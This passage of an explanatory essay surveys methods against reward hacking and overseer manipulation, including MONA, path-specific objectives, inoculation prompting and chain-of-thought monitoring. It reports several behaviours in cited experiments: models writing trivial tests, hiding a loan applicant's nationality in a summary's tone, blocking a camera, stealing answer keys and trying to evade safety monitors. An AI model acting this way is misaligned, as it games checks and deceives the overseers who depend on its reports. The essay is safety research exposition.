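3. An overseer estimates how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to. This estimate is a second reward.
4. The algorithm strengthens or weakens the step according to the sum of the two. Later rewards don't count.

In state *s*, the agent learns to pick the action *a* with the highest value of

*r*<sub>MONA</sub>(*s*, *a*) = *r*<sup>I</sup>(*s*, *a*) + *r*<sup>A</sup>(*s*, *a*),

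where *r*<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward and *r*<sup>A</sup> the approval. Ordinary RL would add the expected value of all later rewards. A MONA agent can still carry out long plans, because the overseer can approve steps that pay off much later, but the foresight comes from the overseer.

Suppose the payment agent can start by writing a proper test, which the reviewer rates at 0.8, or by "tidying" the monitor's settings so that it ignores the payments folder, which she rates at 0.6. At the second step, honest work earns an average reward of 0.5, but an agent that has disabled the monitor can copy the answers and earn 1. Ordinary RL favours the tampering because it leads to a total reward of 1.6, compared with 1.3 for writing the test and then working honestly. MONA favours the test, even if nobody realises what the tidying was for, because it judges the first step only by the reviewer's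 rating.

Farquhar and colleagues used an incentive diagram to prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the immediate result of its action and the two rewards for that action, but no incentive to control any later state or reward.

### Three experiments with MONA

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge scored the tests for correctness but not for how well they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, ordinary RL had taught the model to write the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA model earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers had prompted both models to be bad programmers so that training had something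 to improve, so it is hard to know how much MONA would help a normally prompted model.

The second model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model trained with MONA scored roughly that, while the one trained with ordinary RL scored higher, even though a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality found almost nothing. The model trained with ordinary RL had learned to describe the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English, and then to reject negative summaries.

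The third experiment used a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera first can score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from the published data:

| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% |
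| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA also retrained an agent that initially always blocked the camera. But the two experiments with language models had only two steps each, and the longer experiment used a toy environment, so there is little evidence yet about tasks with hundreds of steps.

### The approver becomes the one to predict

MONA removes the reward for getting around an overseer several steps later, but it also rewards the agent for the overseer's approval at every step. Farquhar and colleagues accept that this gives the agent an incentive to manipulate whoever approves, for example by convincing them that an action will turn out well. If a clever description raised the reviewer's estimate of the "tidying" from 0.6 to 0.9, MONA would favour the tampering too.

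So MONA weakens only the agent's use of its overseer model, and only in plans that span several steps. It probably strengthens prediction of the overseer, because an ordinary agent may have to satisfy the reviewer only once, at the end of a 500-step task, while a MONA agent could have to satisfy her 500 times. Agents with only next-step goals can do without a world model in the technical sense, but a MONA agent's next-step reward depends on a reviewer who is thinking far ahead.

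A variation on the loan experiment shows how an agent can come to exploit its approver. A frozen model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the result served as the approval. The agent soon learned to signal nationality to the frozen model through the summary's tone. It had learned what swayed its approver, or at least picked up a habit that worked.

Approval therefore has to depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer, not on how it turns out. This can make the agent less capable, because it won't learn a good strategy that its overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which top players first took for a blunder. In theory, the agent need not lose any capability if the approval is perfect. If the approval instead reflects the results an expert would expect to get by taking over after each step, the agent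 does at least as well as that expert.

Realistic approval is less accurate. When Heath replaced the ideal approval in the camera game with a learned classifier, the best version never blocked the camera to score twice, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so much of the drop in performance may come from too little training.

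### Ignoring reward that comes from changing the reviewer

A developer could instead stop rewarding one particular way of succeeding, however many steps it takes. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A person's political beliefs are an example. The agent gets credit for every effect of its action on the reward, except those that come from changing the delicate part.

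In their example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1. The short route gives 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and gets 10. A path-specific agent values every action as if the person would stay where they are, so it values the short route at zero and takes the long one. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short route.

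Suppose the payment agent can submit a careful change, which the reviewer accepts 70% of the time, or a hasty one with a reassuring note. The note makes her less strict, so she accepts the hasty change 90% of the time, when under her usual standards she would accept it only 40% of the time. An ordinary agent writes the note because 90% is higher than 70%. A path-specific agent uses the 40% figure for the hasty change instead, so it does the careful work.

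However, the agent in the ice-cream example must still track where the person is. The payment agent would have no reason to change its reviewer's standards, but it could still gain by predicting them. The method weakens only the agent's reason to influence its overseer.

The developer would also find it hard to specify which path to exclude. If the developer excluded every path that passes through the reviewer's verdict, the agent would have no reward left. The developer has to separate notes that help the reviewer understand the bug from notes that lull her into approval, although both affect her verdict in much the same way.

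The developer must also estimate what the reviewer would have decided without the note. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest simulating what would have happened under a trusted policy, forecasting how the delicate part normally changes, or assuming it stays as it was. A company could approximate this by asking a second reviewer, who hasn't seen the note, to score the change. Over more than one step, experiments alone can't determine the effect, so the developer needs further assumptions.

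The researchers tested path-specific training on a simulated recommendation system whose users grow fonder of whatever it shows them. The training slowed the change in users' tastes without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and it added less than 15% to the training time. It couldn't stop the change entirely, because even random recommendations shifted users' tastes a little. Similarly, a reviewer who reads hundreds of an agent's changes might get used to its style even if the agent has no incentive to make that happen.

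### Graders with less to exploit

A more familiar remedy is to reward results that a program can verify, so the agent has no judge's preferences to predict. The agent may still gain by guessing what the program's hidden tests cover and neglecting everything else.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) show how badly training can go when graders have such flaws. They trained a large Claude model with RL on 80 of Anthropic's production environments that they knew to be exploitable. In simulated hacking exercises, the resulting model attacked outside systems to steal an answer key, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat. It appeared well behaved in tests without a clear grader. The checkpoint they started from never made unauthorised attacks, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of exploitable graders from that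 of more RL.

After its models attacked real systems, Anthropic renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that reward misbehaviour. It also warns that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. Better graders may not stop models from thinking about grading, because metagaming rose during o3's training even though successful exploits stayed rare. Verified rewards weaken prediction of a judge's preferences and reduce the reward for acting on it, but they have much less effect on detection. They also limit training to rewarding what a program can check, which for payment software might leave out whether a colleague could understand the code.

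Developers can also make graders harder to predict. Suppose the agent in the earlier example couldn't tell the strict reviewers from the lenient ones. It would do best to send everyone the long report, so training would reward writing for the average reviewer. The agent would still learn what reviewers generally prefer, but it wouldn't learn to adapt to a particular reviewer, a useful skill in a real job.

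The LessWrong post *Anthropic has some alignment problems* applies similar reasoning to cheating, arguing that developers don't have to fix every exploitable environment as long as agents can't identify a group of tasks on which cheating reliably earns more than honest work. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.6, an undetected exploit earns 1 and a detected one loses 1. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating earns 1 − 2*p* on average, which is more than honest work earns only when *p* is below 0.2. Checks that catch 30% of exploits would therefore be enough to make honest work the better option, unless the agent could recognise tasks where they catch only 5%.

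This deterrent may itself depend on modelling overseers, because an agent that reasons its way to honesty must believe it will be checked. The late o3 checkpoint often didn't believe this. RL could also make restraint a habit, because exploits would lose reward on average.

Trying to please a grader doesn't always help an agent much. In *GRACE-DS* (2026), researchers prompted data-science agents to maximise the reward for their working process, with the grading criteria either hidden or disclosed. The agents' reward rose slightly at most, and the quality of their results on hidden tests fell. But the experiment changed only the prompts, and training might have taught the agents to exploit the criteria more effectively.

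In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) deliberately use a model's ability to respond to its grader. Their model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right, and the reward partly favoured agreeing with the user. Each training prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, the researchers told the model that its evaluator couldn't be swayed at all, a case not included in training. The model approved 21.6% of wrong answers and was 73.8% accurate, compared with 47.9% and 51.5% for a model trained without the descriptions. The method failed in three of nine runs. Where it worked, the model did better at the task because it adapted to what it was told about its overseer.

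### Giving permission to cheat

Inoculation prompting keeps the flawed reward and changes the instructions. During training, developers explicitly ask for the unwanted behaviour in the prompt, for example by telling the model to hard-code answers that pass the tests. They drop the instruction after training. They hope that a model that cheats on request won't learn to cheat without being asked. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that this reduced unwanted behaviour in four finetuning settings without a substantial loss of the skills they wanted to teach.

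Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested inoculation with RL. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on coding problems with faulty tests until it exploited the tests almost every time. Without inoculation, the model also became more willing to misbehave elsewhere, for instance by framing a colleague for a violation. When the prompt said that exploiting the tests was acceptable, the model still learned the exploits, but its other misbehaviour stayed close to that of models that had never learned to exploit the tests.

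Jose and Stastny note, however, that inoculation produced no measurable gain on the models tested in Golechha, Black and Bloom's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the UK AI Security Institute's replication of earlier work on reward hacking.

How the model receives the permission also matters. Jose and Stastny put the same message into about 56,000 synthetic documents and trained a model on them before RL. The model produced statements approving of reward hacking, but after RL it was more misaligned than models that had not been trained on such documents. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others, where higher is worse.

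If inoculation works, it limits where the model uses information about its graders. It doesn't remove that information, and a prompt about passing tests may make the model think about graders more. These experiments measured misbehaviour, so they don't show whether the inoculated models became worse at predicting their graders. The loss of skill may also be larger in RL than in finetuning, since a model that passes by exploiting the tests gets little practice at solving the problem.

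### Systems that answer questions without acting

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more radical change, a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own in the world. One part would form theories to explain what it observes, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would be trained to give accurate probabilities, whether or not people liked the answers.

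Such a system might predict overseers very well. If someone asked how likely the reviewer was to reject a change, a good answer would require information about her. The design is meant to keep the system from using such predictions, because it wouldn't choose its answers for their effect on her.

The main drawback is that the system can't repair payment software by itself. Someone could write a program that asks it to rate 100 possible changes and submits the one most likely to win approval, but together the program and the system would be an agent with an excellent model of its reviewer. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the system as a guardrail that blocks an agent's actions when they are too likely to cause harm, which would give the agent another overseer to predict. Their 2025 paper sets out a research plan, so it doesn't show how much task skill the approach would preserve.

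### Why penalising visible reasoning may only hide it

Lowering a model's score whenever it writes about graders can reduce how often it uses information about them, but silent use can remain after the visible reasoning is gone. Suppose that in 100 successful attempts, a model reasons openly about the grader in 30, uses the same information silently in 10 and doesn't use it in the other 60. If training eliminates the 30 and leaves the others in proportion, the visible rate falls from 30% to zero, while the true rate falls from 40% to about 14%. If using this information still raises the score, further training will favour the silent attempts.

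The best-known evidence comes from Baker and colleagues' 2025 study of coding agents. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) reports that, in this study, a monitor that read an agent's chain of thought caught far more reward hacking than one that saw only its actions, but training against the chain-of-thought monitor taught models to hide their intent.

The loan experiment is good evidence that a model can use information without stating it, but weak evidence that the penalty taught the model to hide that information from the monitor. In one run, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues mistakenly rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality.

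Training against probes has the same problem, because a model could keep the information in a form the probe misses. Developers would then also lose the probe as a way to measure it. OpenAI is therefore checking new detection methods against the metagaming that models write down, while people can still read it.

Developers could instead discard the flagged attempts so that they don't affect training. *Steering RL Training* compares penalizing flagged attempts with discarding them, in a coding environment where a Qwen model cheated 79% of the time without either. The monitors included a probe and another language model. Discarding avoids punishing the model for being caught, but cheating that the monitor misses still earns reward under both methods.

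Højmark and colleagues warn that a penalty may also just correct the model's guess about what its grader rewards. Khursheed and colleagues tested whether developers could prevent such problems by teaching a model better values first. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model with public weights, to follow a short constitution that included the rule "Never Game an Evaluation". The trained model exploited stated grading rules less often in simple writing tasks, and it scored close to the original model on scientific knowledge and following instructions. But it cheated about as often as before on realistic coding tasks with contradictory tests.

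The researchers then applied RL in coding environments that rewarded cheating. The original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on one set of impossible problems. The models trained on the constitution learned to cheat too, and monitors caught a smaller share of their exploits. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution didn't reduce the cheating. So a model can have a rule against gaming evaluations and still be good at general tasks, but in this experiment the rule didn't stop models from learning to cheat when cheating was rewarded.

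Newer models sometimes defy a grader. When Højmark and colleagues stated a grader's preference in the user's message, GPT-5.5 was much more likely than the o3 checkpoints to recognise a test of its preferences and then choose against the grader, though it didn't metagame more than the late o3 checkpoint. GPT-5.5 may care less about pleasing graders, or it may have concluded that the real evaluators wanted to see it resist the grader in the prompt.
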